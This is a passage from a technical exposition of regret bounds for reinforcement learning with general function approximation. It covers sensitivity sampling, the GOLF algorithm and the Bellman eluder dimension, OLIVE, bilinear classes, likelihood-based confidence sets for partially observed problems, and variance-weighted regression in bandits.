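Wang and colleagues solve this by computing the bonus from a small weighted subset of the data. The subset has to preserve the empirical distance between every pair of functions. For a data set $Z$, they define the sensitivity of a point $z$ as the largest share of a squared distance that it can account for:

$$\max_{f,f'}\ \frac{(f(z)-f'(z))^2}{\sum_{x\in Z}(f(x)-f'(x))^2},$$

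where the maximum is over pairs whose squared distance on $Z$ is at least a small number λ. Each point enters the subset with a probability $p_z$ proportional to its sensitivity, up to a maximum of 1, and it then counts $1/p_z$ times. The weights make each squared distance correct on average.

Suppose the data contain 10,000 visits to one point and a single visit to another, and the values at the two points are unrelated. Each of the 10,000 visits has sensitivity 1/10,000, and the single visit has sensitivity 1. A uniform sample of 100 visits misses the rare point 99% of the time. If $p_z$ is 100 times the sensitivity, capped at 1, the subset always includes the rare visit, with weight 1, and about 100 of the others, each with weight 100.

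The sensitivities in this example add up to 2, the number of distinct points. In general, their sum is at most the eluder dimension times two logarithms. The proof reuses the sorting argument from the regret bound. Each point has a pair of functions that attains its sensitivity, and the proof first collects points whose pairs differ by similar amounts at those points. It then sorts each collection into groups so that a point in the $j$-th group depends on each of the $j-1$ groups before it. The point's pair must then differ on all of those earlier groups, which limits its sensitivity to about $2/j$. No group has more than $d$ members, so the sensitivities in each collection sum to at most about $2d(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$, which grows logarithmically with the amount of data.

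The subset therefore has about $d\log N(\mathcal F)$ distinct points, where the second factor comes from a union bound over pairs of functions. After rounding each point to a cover of the state–action space with $N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)$ elements, the number of possible bonuses satisfies, up to logarithms,

$$\log|\mathcal W| \approx d\,\log N(\mathcal F)\,\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A).$$

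The bonus computed from the subset is at least the width of the confidence set built from all the data with squared radius $\beta$, and at most the width with squared radius $9\beta+12$. The lower bound keeps the estimates optimistic, and the upper bound allows the usual counting of points where the width is large.

The proof bounds the number of distinct points by 6,912 times the eluder dimension times three logarithmic factors, one of which is $\log N(\mathcal F)$. With ten features and a million steps, the bound is several billion, so it does not guarantee any reduction in a run of that length.

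### The regret bound and the closure assumption

Combining these pieces gives, with high probability, a regret of order

$$H\,d\,\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F)\,\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)\cdot TH}$$

up to logarithms. If the targets did not move, the factor would be $H\sqrt{d\log N(\mathcal F)\cdot TH}$, so the union bound over bonuses costs an extra $\sqrt{d\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)}$. With $p$ linear features, the regret is proportional to $p^2$, compared with $p$ for fixed targets. Wang and colleagues note that a finer analysis of the sampling step, available only for linear functions, lowers this to $p^{3/2}$.

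The result assumes that the class $\mathcal F$ contains the backup $r+PV$ for every function $V$ from states to $[0,H]$. This is stronger than realizability, which only requires $\mathcal F$ to contain the optimal value function. The assumption holds for linear Markov decision processes, and for unstructured problems if $\mathcal F$ contains every function.

The assumption refers only to value functions, but it restricts the transitions severely. Let $V$ equal $H$ on some set $B$ of states and 0 elsewhere. The backup is then the reward plus $H$ times the probability that the next state is in $B$, and $\mathcal F$ has to contain this function for every set $B$. A small class can satisfy this only if the transition probabilities have a simple form.

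NeurIPS published its reviews of *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020). One reviewer called the assumption harsh and suggested the weaker condition that only backups of functions in $\mathcal F$ have to lie in $\mathcal F$. Another doubted the paper's claim to avoid explicit assumptions about the model, for much the same reason that the example with $B$ illustrates. Two reviewers questioned whether anyone could compute the bonus efficiently outside the linear case.

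Wang and colleagues also allow the closure to hold only up to an error ζ at every point, which adds a term $\sqrt{d H\zeta}$ per step to the regret bound. With $d = H = 10$ and ζ = 0.01, this term equals 1, the largest reward possible in a step, so the bound is useless unless ζ is well below $1/(dH)$. The square root is a weakness of the proof, which increases β in proportion to ζ, whereas the earlier calculation for a misspecified class required an increase proportional only to the square of the error.

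| | Osband and Van Roy | Ayoub and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression target | next state | value of next state when observed | value of next state, recomputed every episode |
| Main assumption | class contains the true rewards and transitions; Lipschitz future value | class contains the true transitions | class contains the backup of every $V$ |
| Leading regret term, up to logarithms | $K\sigma_P\sqrt{d_Kd_E\,TH}$, plus a similar term for rewards | $H\sqrt{d\log N\cdot TH}$ | $Hd\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F)\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)\cdot TH}$ |
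| Guarantee | average over the prior | each true model | each true process |

### Changing the policy rarely

Wang and colleagues' algorithm refits all its value functions before every episode, on a growing data set. If each regression takes time proportional to the number of data points, the total time grows like $T^2$. Frequent policy changes can also be a problem, for example in medicine, where each new treatment rule has to pass safety checks before doctors use it.

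Most new observations barely change the confidence set, so the learner does not have to recompute its policy after each one. Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, make the sampling sequential. When a point arrives, the learner computes the point's sensitivity relative to the small subset kept so far, and adds the point with probability proportional to that sensitivity. It recomputes the policy only if the subset has changed. Otherwise the old bonus still matches the current subset exactly, so the regret is still at most about twice the sum of the bonuses.

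Now let $d$ be the largest of the eluder dimension and the two log-covering numbers. The subset for each step $h$ changes about $d^2$ times, up to logarithms, so the policy changes about $d^2H$ times over the run. The regret bound is the same as before, and the total computing time grows in proportion to $T$ if regression takes linear time. Kong and colleagues also apply the method to exploration without rewards. After about $d^4H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, again with about $d^2H$ policy changes, their learner can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any reward function specified afterwards.

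Velegkas, Yang and Karbasi (2022), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, use the same sampling with both value iteration and value-targeted regression, and study problems in which every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some gap Δ. They prove that the regret then grows only like a power of $\log T$. For value iteration it is of order

$$\frac{d_E^2\,\log N(\mathcal F)\,\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)\,H^5\log^4 T}{\Delta}.$$

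The proof divides the episodes' shortfalls into ranges that double in size and bounds how many episodes can fall in each, much as in the bandit case. Because of the factor $H^5$, the bound can take many episodes to drop below the usual $\sqrt T$ bound. With ten linear features, $H = 10$ and Δ = 0.1, this takes about $10^{12}$ episodes, ignoring logarithms. Velegkas and colleagues left open the best dependence on $H$.

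Random sampling uses more policy changes than necessary. In *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Gu (2023) replace it with a deterministic rule that recomputes the policy once the new data are informative enough, as measured by their accumulated sensitivity. The sum of the sensitivities is on the order of the eluder dimension, so the policy changes only about $d_EH$ times. Zhao, He and Gu also prove a nearly matching lower bound for all algorithms.

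Updating less often also helps with the moving target. The algorithm never increases its value estimates, so the class of possible value functions becomes more complex with each update, and updating rarely keeps that class small. Combined with regression weights based on estimated variances, this removes the extra factor that came from the union bound over bonuses. The closure assumption must be slightly stronger, because the function class must also contain the expected squares of the targets.

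The table compares the bounds for a linear Markov decision process with $p$ features, when the total reward of an episode is at most 1 and the transitions may differ from step to step. It omits logarithms and lower-order terms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | $p^2H\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Kong and colleagues | $p^2H\sqrt T$ | $p^2H$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | $p\sqrt{HT}$ | $pH$ |

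For ten features and $H = 20$, the last row gives a bound of a few hundred policy changes, times logarithmic factors, however many episodes are run. The regret in that row matches the lower bound for linear Markov decision processes up to logarithmic factors when $T$ is large. *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (2023) extends the sampling idea to policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps instead of computing it from value estimates, and also bounds the number of policy changes.

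## Confidence sets built from Bellman error

Value iteration with bonuses needs a larger β and a function class that contains the backup of every value function. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) avoids both requirements with the GOLF algorithm (global optimism based on local fitting). The learner keeps the candidate value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on its data, and acts on the one that predicts the most reward from the starting state.

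A candidate $f = (f_1,\dots,f_H)$ now has one function for each step, with $f_h$ from a class $\mathcal F_h$ of functions with values between 0 and 1. Every episode starts in the same state $s_1$, rewards are deterministic, and an episode's total reward is at most 1. Write $\mathcal B_h$ for the Bellman operator at step $h$. The Bellman error of $f$ is

$$e^f_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathcal B_h f_{h+1}(s,a),$$

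with $f_{H+1}=0$. The optimal value function $Q^*$ has zero Bellman error everywhere.

### Why the squared error is biased

The learner cannot compute $\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}$, because that requires averaging over all possible next states. After a transition to $s'$ it can only compute the target

$$y = r + \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a') .$$

The target equals the backup on average, but squaring adds a second term:

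$$\mathbb E\left[(f_h(s,a) - y)^2 \mid s,a\right] = e^f_h(s,a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left(\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a\right).$$

The noise variance in the squared Bellman error depends on $f_{h+1}$, so comparing candidates by this error favours those that assign similar values to all next states. In a bandit, the variance is the same for every candidate and cancels when we compare two of them.

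Suppose an episode has two steps and only one action. The first step gives no reward and leads to state $x$ or $y$ with probability 1/2 each. The second step gives a reward of 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$. The true values are 1/2 at the start, 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, and their squared error is 1/4 per episode at the first step and 0 at the second. A wrong candidate with values 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 has a squared error of 1/16 at each step, or 1/8 in total. Even with unlimited data, minimising the raw squared error would therefore choose the wrong candidate over the true values.

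*Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) calls this the double sampling problem, after its oldest remedy, which Baird proposed in 1995. If the learner could draw two independent next states from the same state and action, it could estimate the variance and subtract it. But *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that most systems have no simulator and no way to return to the previous state.

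### Subtracting the best fit

The variance depends on the target and not on the function that we fit to it. So any function $g$ that tries to predict the same target has the same variance in its expected loss:

$$\mathbb E\left[(g(s,a) - y)^2 \mid s,a\right] = \left(g(s,a)-\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}(s,a)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\left(\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\,\middle|\,s,a\right).$$

GOLF uses a second function class $\mathcal G_h$, which may be the same as $\mathcal F_h$, to remove the variance from the expected squared loss. If $\mathcal G_h$ contains the Bellman backup $\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}$, the smallest expected loss in $\mathcal G_h$ is exactly the variance, and subtracting it leaves the squared Bellman error. A slightly generalised form of completeness requires that $\mathcal G_h$ contain $\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}$ for every $f_{h+1}\in\mathcal F_{h+1}$.

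In the example, the wrong candidate now has an excess loss of 1/16 per episode at the second step, where the best fit predicts the rewards perfectly. At the first step, the true values have a squared error of 1/4 per episode, but the best constant's total loss is on average only 1/4 smaller than theirs, regardless of the number of episodes.

The idea of cancelling the variance with an auxiliary function is older than GOLF. *SBEED* (2017) uses it and notes that Antos and others had already observed it.

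If completeness fails, even the best $g$ does not match the backup, so the subtraction removes more than the variance. A candidate with a large Bellman error may then appear to have a small one. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes the usual measure of this failure, the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest gap between a candidate's backup and the best $g$ for it. Completeness is also an awkward assumption because enlarging a class can break it, and Li notes that adding a single function may be enough. A separate $\mathcal G$ helps a little, since enlarging $\mathcal G$ alone never breaks the condition and only increases β. But the learner has to choose $\mathcal G$ without knowing the transitions.

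### The algorithm

For any function $g$ and candidate $f$, let

$$L_{t,h}(g,f_{h+1}) = \sum_{i<t}\left(g(s^i_h,a^i_h) - r^i_h - \max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s^i_{h+1},a')\right)^2$$

be the loss of $g$ against the target of $f$ on the data from step $h$ of past episodes. GOLF starts with the set $\mathcal F_1^{\mathrm{conf}}$ of all candidates and no data. In episode $t$ it does the following:

1. Choose the candidate $f^t$ in the current set with the largest value $\max_a f_1(s_1,a)$.
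2. Follow its greedy policy $\pi_t$, which takes the action with the largest $f^t_h(s_h,a)$ at every step $h$.
3. Add the transition from each step $h$ to the data for that step.
4. Form the next confidence set, which contains every candidate $f$ that satisfies, for all $h$,

$$L_{t+1,h}(f_h,f_{h+1}) \le \min_{g\in\mathcal G_h}L_{t+1,h}(g,f_{h+1}) + \beta .$$

After $T$ episodes, a learner that wants one good policy picks one of the $T$ policies at random.

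Fitted Q-iteration, a classical algorithm for learning from a fixed data set, sets $f_h$ to the exact minimiser of $L_h(\cdot,f_{h+1})$. GOLF keeps every candidate whose loss is within β of the minimum. Optimism enters only in the first line, through the value at the starting state, so the learner never adds a bonus that the class would have to represent. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that this matters even for linear functions, because the standard bonuses are quadratic in the features and their backups need not be linear. An algorithm with bonuses can therefore fail even when the linear class itself is complete.

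Searching the confidence set for the most favourable candidate is computationally intractable in general. The same 2026 paper reports that, under linear completeness, there appears to be a gap between what a learner can do with enough data and what it can do with limited computing time.

### The choice of β and the two lemmas

Jin and colleagues set

$$\beta = c\,\log\frac{N(1/T)\,TH}{\delta},$$

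where $N$ is the covering number of the two classes together and $c$ is a constant that they do not compute. For finite classes we can get an explicit value from the supermartingale lemma for least squares. Fix a step $h$, a candidate's next function $f_{h+1}$, and a function $g$. The targets are then noisy observations of $\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}$, and the noise stays within an interval of length 1, so σ = 1/2. The lemma gives, with probability at least $1-\delta'$ and in all episodes at once,

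$$L_{t,h}(g,f_{h+1}) \ge L_{t,h}(\mathcal B_hf_{h+1},f_{h+1}) + \tfrac12\sum_{i<t}\left(g-\mathcal B_hf_{h+1}\right)^2(s^i_h,a^i_h) - \log\frac1{\delta'} .$$

With $\mathcal G=\mathcal F$ and at most $|\mathcal F|$ functions per step, a union bound over every pair $(g,f_{h+1})$ and every step gives

$$\beta = \log\frac{H|\mathcal F|^2}{\delta} .$$

For 1,024 functions per step, $H=10$ and δ = 0.05, GOLF's margin is about 19.2. The wrong candidate in the two-step example would drop out of the set after 307 episodes. In a bandit with the same class and noise, the loss-level set had a margin of 9.9. GOLF's margin is about twice as large because its union bound covers the targets as well as the functions fitted to them. The union bound does not have to cover bonuses.

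By the first lemma, $Q^*$ stays in the set. The backup of $Q^*_{h+1}$ is $Q^*_h$, so the inequality implies that no $g$ has a loss more than β below that of $Q^*_h$. This step needs realizability but not completeness.

The second lemma states that every member of the set has a small summed squared Bellman error. Under completeness, the backup is one of the functions $g$ in the minimum, so a member's loss is at most β above the loss of its backup. Combining this with the inequality gives

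$$\sum_{i<t} e^f_h(s^i_h,a^i_h)^2 \le 4\beta .$$

Jin and colleagues prove both this bound and a version that averages over everything the past policies could have visited:

$$\sum_{i<t}\mathbb E^{\pi_i}\left[e^f_h(s_h,a_h)^2\right] \le O(\beta).$$

The averaged version needs a Bernstein-type inequality, because the visited states and actions are themselves random.

### From past policies to the next one

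Since $Q^*$ is in the set, $f^t$ promises at least the optimal value at $s_1$. Splitting the difference between its promise and what its policy earns into one-step errors, as before, gives

$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_t}_1(s_1) \le \max_a f^t_1(s_1,a) - V^{\pi_t}_1(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E^{\pi_t}\left[e^{f^t}_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The regret of an episode is therefore at most the sum of the average Bellman errors of $f^t$ under its own policy. The second lemma bounds the errors of $f^t$ only under earlier policies. As in the bandit, we need a dimension that limits how often a candidate can have small errors on past data and a large error on the next.

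The regret depends only on average Bellman errors over the states that a policy visits, so the dimension needs to measure only these averages. Suppose that at some step there is one action, every policy sees one of a million pictures chosen uniformly at random, and each candidate has a Bellman error of 1 at one picture and 0 at all others. The eluder dimension, which counts single points, is a million, because the learner would have to see every picture to know the error at each. But every candidate's average error is one millionth under any policy, so the regret from this step is negligible even if the learner never finds out which pictures the candidates get wrong.

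Jin and colleagues therefore replace points by probability distributions. For a class $\Phi$ of functions, a distribution $\nu$ is ε-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some $\varphi\in\Phi$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[\varphi]\right)^2}\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\mathbb E_\nu[\varphi]\right|>\varepsilon .$$

The distributional eluder dimension of a function class $\Phi$ is the length of the longest sequence of distributions from a given family in which each is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, with the same $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$ for every distribution. It equals the ordinary eluder dimension of a class $\mathcal F$ when the family contains only point masses and $\Phi$ consists of the differences between members of $\mathcal F$.

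The Bellman eluder dimension is the largest distributional eluder dimension of the Bellman errors $e^f_h$ over all steps $h$. Jin and colleagues allow two families of distributions: the state–action distributions that the candidates' greedy policies produce at step $h$, and the point masses on single state–action pairs. Neither family always gives the smaller dimension. Averaging over a policy's distribution reduces the dimension in the example with the pictures, but it can destroy structure that exists at each point. In a generalised linear class, for example, an average of nonlinear functions is no longer a function of a few features.

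With $H=1$, the Bellman error is the difference between a candidate reward function and the true one. The Bellman eluder dimension for single points is then the version of the eluder dimension that compares every function with a fixed reference, where the reference is the true reward function rather than the worst-case function in the class.

### The regret bound

Because $(\mathbb E[e])^2\le\mathbb E[e^2]$, the second lemma bounds the sum of squared average errors that appears in the definition. The sorting argument for bandits then works with distributions in place of actions. If the summed squares are at most $\beta'$, then at each step at most $(\beta'/\varepsilon^2+1)\,d$ episodes can have an average error above ε, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension. Adding up the errors as before and summing over the $H$ steps gives, with high probability,

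$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le O\left(H\sqrt{d\,\beta\,T}\right),$$

with $d$ at scale $1/\sqrt T$ and for whichever of the two families gives the smaller value. To find a policy within ε of optimal, GOLF needs about $H^2d\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms.

With the explicit constants for single points, the leading term is $4H\sqrt{d\beta T}$. For $d=10$ and the values used above, this term falls below the trivial bound $T$ only after about 300,000 episodes.

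With rewards scaled in the same way, the bound of Wang and colleagues for value iteration with bonuses is larger than GOLF's by a factor of $\sqrt{d\log N(\mathcal S\times\mathcal A)}$. The extra factor comes from a union bound over bonuses, which GOLF avoids. GOLF's completeness assumption is also weaker, because only backups of functions in the class have to lie in the class. In a linear problem with $p$ features, GOLF's regret bound is of order $pH\sqrt T$, which is smaller than the bound of Wang and colleagues by a factor of $p$ and larger than that of Zhao and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The bound of Zhao and colleagues is for linear Markov decision processes, a special case of linear completeness.

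GOLF recomputes its set and its policy in every episode. Xiong, Wang and Yang (2023), in *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, update both only when new data would improve the estimates considerably. The learner changes its policy only about $dH\log T$ times, and its regret is still of order $\sqrt T$. The proof needs a slightly stronger eluder-type condition, which bounds the sum of the squared errors at the chosen points as well as the sum of the errors. The single-point version of the Bellman eluder dimension implies this condition. *Eluder dimension* (2026) extends GOLF to losses other than squared error.

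### Which problems the bound covers

In a problem with $S$ unrelated states and $A$ actions, the Bellman eluder dimension measured on single points is at most $SA$, the number of points. If a class is complete, its Bellman eluder dimension is at most its eluder dimension, because the backup of a candidate is another member of the class and each Bellman error is therefore a difference between two members. This bound applies to complete classes of linear, generalised linear and kernel functions.

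The other large family consists of problems with low Bellman rank, a notion that Jiang and others introduced in 2017. The Bellman rank is the smallest $d$ for which the average error of a candidate $f$ under the policy of another candidate $f'$ has the form

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_{f'}}\left[e^f_h(s_h,a_h)\right] = \langle\phi_h(f),\psi_h(f')\rangle$$

with $d$-dimensional vectors. The errors are then linear functions of the $d$ features of a policy, and the determinant proof for linear classes bounds the Bellman eluder dimension by order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

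Jin and colleagues also give an example where the Bellman eluder dimension is small but the eluder dimension and the Bellman rank are both large. There are $m$ actions that all pay 0, and the $i$-th candidate predicts 2 for action $i$ and 1 for every other action. Any two candidates differ at only two actions, so pairs of candidates make $m-1$ actions independent. But every candidate is wrong by at least 1 at every action, so a few plays can rule them all out, and the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5. As stated, the class violates realizability because it does not contain the true function, which is 0 everywhere, but adding that function fixes this without affecting the conclusion.

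GOLF can also succeed without a small Bellman eluder dimension if the problem has coverability, meaning that one distribution covers all the states and actions that any policy is likely to visit.

### Averaging instead of squaring

Jiang and others proposed a different way around the variance bias. The unsquared error $f_h(s,a)-y$ has the right mean, so a learner can average it over many episodes of one policy without bias. In each phase of their algorithm, OLIVE, the learner runs the most optimistic remaining candidate's policy for many episodes and estimates that candidate's average Bellman error at each step. If the sum of these errors is small, the candidate's optimistic prediction is nearly correct and the learner stops. Otherwise the learner picks a step where the error is large, collects more episodes with the same policy, and removes every candidate whose average error at that step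 exceeds a threshold.

$Q^*$ has zero average Bellman error under every policy, so OLIVE never removes it if the error estimates are accurate. OLIVE removes a candidate when its estimated error exceeds a threshold about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the one that defines a large error. So for a surviving candidate, the square root of the sum of squared errors under up to $d$ earlier policies is below the larger threshold. If that candidate then has a large error under its own policy, the distribution induced by that policy is independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most $d$ times per step, so OLIVE stops within $dH+1$ phases.

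OLIVE does not require completeness, but it uses fresh data in every phase and needs about $H^3d^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is $Hd$ times as many as GOLF. Its guarantee requires the dimension to be small for the distributions that policies produce, and a small dimension for single points is not enough. Jin and colleagues give no sublinear regret bound for OLIVE, and implementing its optimistic step is NP-hard in the worst case.

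### Whose action enters the average

The average Bellman error above takes both the state and the action from the policy of $f'$. Jin and colleagues call this the Q-type version. In the V-type version, the policy of $f'$ determines the state, and the greedy policy of $f$ chooses the action at step $h$. The two versions agree when $f=f'$, the case that matters for regret, but they can have very different ranks.

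Suppose that each state is a picture, that each picture belongs to one of two hidden situations, and that only the situation and the action determine the reward and what happens next. The policy that led to step $h$ then affects the state only through the probability of each situation. In the V-type version, the average error of $f$ is

$$\sum_{z=1}^2 \Pr(z\mid\pi_{f'})\;\mathbb E\left[e^f_h(s,\pi_f(s))\mid z\right],$$

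an inner product of two-dimensional vectors, so the rank is at most 2 however many pictures there are. In the Q-type version, the action also depends on how $\pi_{f'}$ reacts to each picture, and the sum no longer separates in this way.

In the V-type version, the learner has to evaluate actions that its current policy would not take. V-type GOLF therefore follows $\pi_t$ up to step $h$ and then takes a random action, using a separate episode for each step. This multiplies the required data by the number of actions and rules out a regret bound for the algorithm as it stands. The Q-type version suits problems with infinitely many actions, such as linear-quadratic control. Some linear problems with a complete class also have a small Q-type rank but an arbitrarily large V-type rank.

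### Comparison with bilinear classes

In the same year, Du and others proposed bilinear classes, which also use inner products between a vector for the candidate and a vector for the policy. The error can be any suitable substitute for the Bellman error, such as the error of a transition model. The structure has to be linear in some feature space, whereas the Bellman eluder dimension needs no linear structure but applies only to Bellman errors.

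*A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the two theories' upper bounds on the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of optimal. The table omits logarithms, and its middle two rows also omit the covering number.

| Problem | Bellman eluder dimension | Bilinear classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Markov decision process, $p$ features | $p^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $p^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
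| Bellman rank $p$, $A$ actions | $pH^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $p^2H^5A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Eluder dimension $d_E$ | $d_EH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | not covered |
| Mixture of $p$ known transition models | not covered | $p^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

The Bellman rank entry in the middle column is in rounds of V-type GOLF, and each round takes $H$ episodes. Chen and colleagues cover all four rows with another variant of the eluder dimension that uses candidate functions in place of points.

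*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, states that the Bellman eluder dimension is finite whenever the Bellman rank, the bilinear rank or the witness rank is finite. The witness rank is the counterpart of the Bellman rank for classes of transition models. The claim is too strong for the bilinear and witness ranks, since Jin and colleagues write that their framework does not cover problems with low witness rank and that neither theory contains the other.

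### Likelihood sets for partially observed problems

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the learner sees only an observation that depends on a hidden state, so the best action can depend on the whole history. The number of histories grows exponentially with episode length. Measures based on Bellman rank are large even for small problems of this kind.

*Optimistic MLE*, by Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), gives up value functions and works with a class of models, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of observations. The confidence set contains the models $\theta$ whose log-likelihood on all past episodes is within β of the best:

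$$\sum_{i<t}\log P^{\pi_i}_\theta(\tau_i) \ge \max_{\theta'}\sum_{i<t}\log P^{\pi_i}_{\theta'}(\tau_i) - \beta ,$$

where $\tau_i$ is everything the learner saw and did in episode $i$. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is a constant minus the squared loss divided by $2\sigma^2$, so this is the loss-level set again. There is no variance bias, because each model predicts the observations themselves and not a target that changes with the model. The learner picks the model and policy with the highest promised value and collects new data. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) had introduced the algorithm for problems with finitely many states and observations.

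The proof follows the same steps as before. With high probability the true model stays in the set, and every member predicts the outcomes of past policies well. For the model $\theta_t$ that the learner chooses, this means that

$$\sum_{i<t} d_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(P^{\pi_i}_{\theta_t},P^{\pi_i}_{\theta^*}\right)^2 \le O(\beta),$$

where the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Liu and colleagues then assume an eluder-type condition. Whenever the sum above is small in every episode, the sum of the distances at the newly chosen policies, $\sum_t d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P^{\pi_t}_{\theta_t},P^{\pi_t}_{\theta^*})$, may grow only like $\sqrt{d\beta T}$. Total reward is at most $H$, so the optimistic policies together lose at most $H$ times this. This is a regret bound only if the learner gathers its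 data with the optimistic policies themselves. Some problems require extra exploratory actions, whose cost the bound leaves out.

The condition holds when different mixtures of hidden states produce noticeably different observations. Without it, a learner may need exponentially many episodes. The total variation distance sums absolute errors over all possible observations, so Liu and colleagues had to prove a new version of the determinant lemma for sums of absolute values. Unlike earlier versions, it does not depend on the number of possible observations, so it also covers continuous ones.

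Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, applies the method to an opponent who reacts to the learner's last $m$ policies. Regret now compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given the responses that this policy would have provoked. The points in Arora's eluder dimension $d_E$ are policies, and each function gives a model's total prediction error under a policy. Every change of policy costs $m-1$ episodes while the opponent adjusts, so the learner keeps one policy for up to $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$. It stops early if the likelihood of the model behind the policy falls too far below the best. Without that test, a learner could follow a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of the run. The regret is of order

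$$H\sqrt{H\beta\,d_E\,T} + mH\log T$$

up to logarithms.

Arora also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$ by recasting an ordinary bandit as a two-step game with a passive opponent. The bounds therefore match in $T$ and $d_E$, but not in $H$ or β. The dimension can be large. With five hidden states, and three actions and four observations for each player, the bound on $d_E$ is of order 3,600 per step if a single observation is informative, and 57,600 if two consecutive observations are needed. The theorem also assumes that no possible episode has a probability close to zero under any model, which may require smoothing the class first.

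Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory*, extend the argument to an environment whose hidden state is quantum. The learner chooses measurements, and each measurement also disturbs the state. They assume that the outcomes of a measurement determine the state after it through a linear map, and a constant $R$ limits how much this map can magnify errors. Applying the map at every step would magnify errors by a power of $R$ that grows with the length of the episode. They show that the maps cancel against the measurements that follow, so only one factor of $R$ remains from all later steps. An eluder-type bound on sums of absolute values then gives a regret of order $R^2\sqrt T$, times a polynomial in the other quantities. A lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ holds even when $R=1$. Some dependence on $R$ is also unavoidable, since in the hardest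 problems any learner's regret grows linearly for a number of episodes proportional to $R/H$.

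## Bounds that improve when noise or the optimal cost is small

The regret bounds so far grow like $\sqrt T$ even when the rewards have almost no noise, because the squared radius β depends on the noisiest round or on the range of the rewards. A learner with precise observations should have lower regret, but to achieve this it has to build its confidence set differently, and even then a large eluder dimension can keep its regret high.

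### Weighting each observation

Suppose that the noise in round $s$ is sub-Gaussian with its own known parameter $\sigma_s$. If the learner divides each squared error by $\sigma_s^2$ before summing, the supermartingale argument works as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted fit satisfies, in all rounds,

$$\sum_{s<t}\frac{\left(\hat f_t(a_s)-f^*(a_s)\right)^2}{\sigma_s^2} \le 8\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

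An unweighted set has to use the largest $\sigma_s$ for every round. Suppose the learner has played one action 100 times with σ = 0.01, while its other observations have σ = 0.5. With 1,024 functions and δ = 0.05, the weighted inequality limits the error at that action to 0.009, while the unweighted one, with β ≈ 19.9, limits it only to 0.45.

Often only the variance is small. A reward that is 1 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but if observations get the weight $1/\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$, a single reward of 1 would remove the true function from the loss-level set. That observation gives a function that predicts 0.01 an advantage of about 200 over the true function in weighted loss, and the set's margin for 1,024 functions is only about 40.

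The remedy is to give an observation less weight while the remaining functions still disagree about it. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?*, use the following weights for rewards between 0 and 1 with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$w_s = \min\left\{\frac1{\sigma^2},\ \frac1{g_s\sqrt L}\right\}, \qquad g_s = \max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F_s}\frac{|f(a_s)-f'(a_s)|}{\sqrt{1+\sum_{i<s}w_i\left(f(a_i)-f'(a_i)\right)^2}},$$

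where $L$ is a logarithm of $|\mathcal F|$, $T$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\sigma$. The uncertainty $g_s$ is large when two functions agree on past data but differ at $a_s$. The confidence set contains the functions within a weighted squared distance of $102L$ from the weighted fit, so two members differ at $a_s$ by at most $g_s\sqrt{1+408L}$. Multiplied by $w_s$, this is at most about 20 however large $g_s$ is, so no single reward can tip the comparison.

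### Sorting observations by width

Pacchiano (2024), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, limits the effect of lucky rewards without weighting the regression. For each threshold τ = 1, 1/2, 1/4, ..., the learner runs a separate regression on the past rounds whose width was at most τ. A function in the confidence set can be wrong by at most τ in those rounds, so the squared radius is of order $(\tau+\sigma^2)\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, without the usual constant term for the range of the rewards. The learner keeps only the functions that lie in the confidence set for every threshold and acts optimistically.

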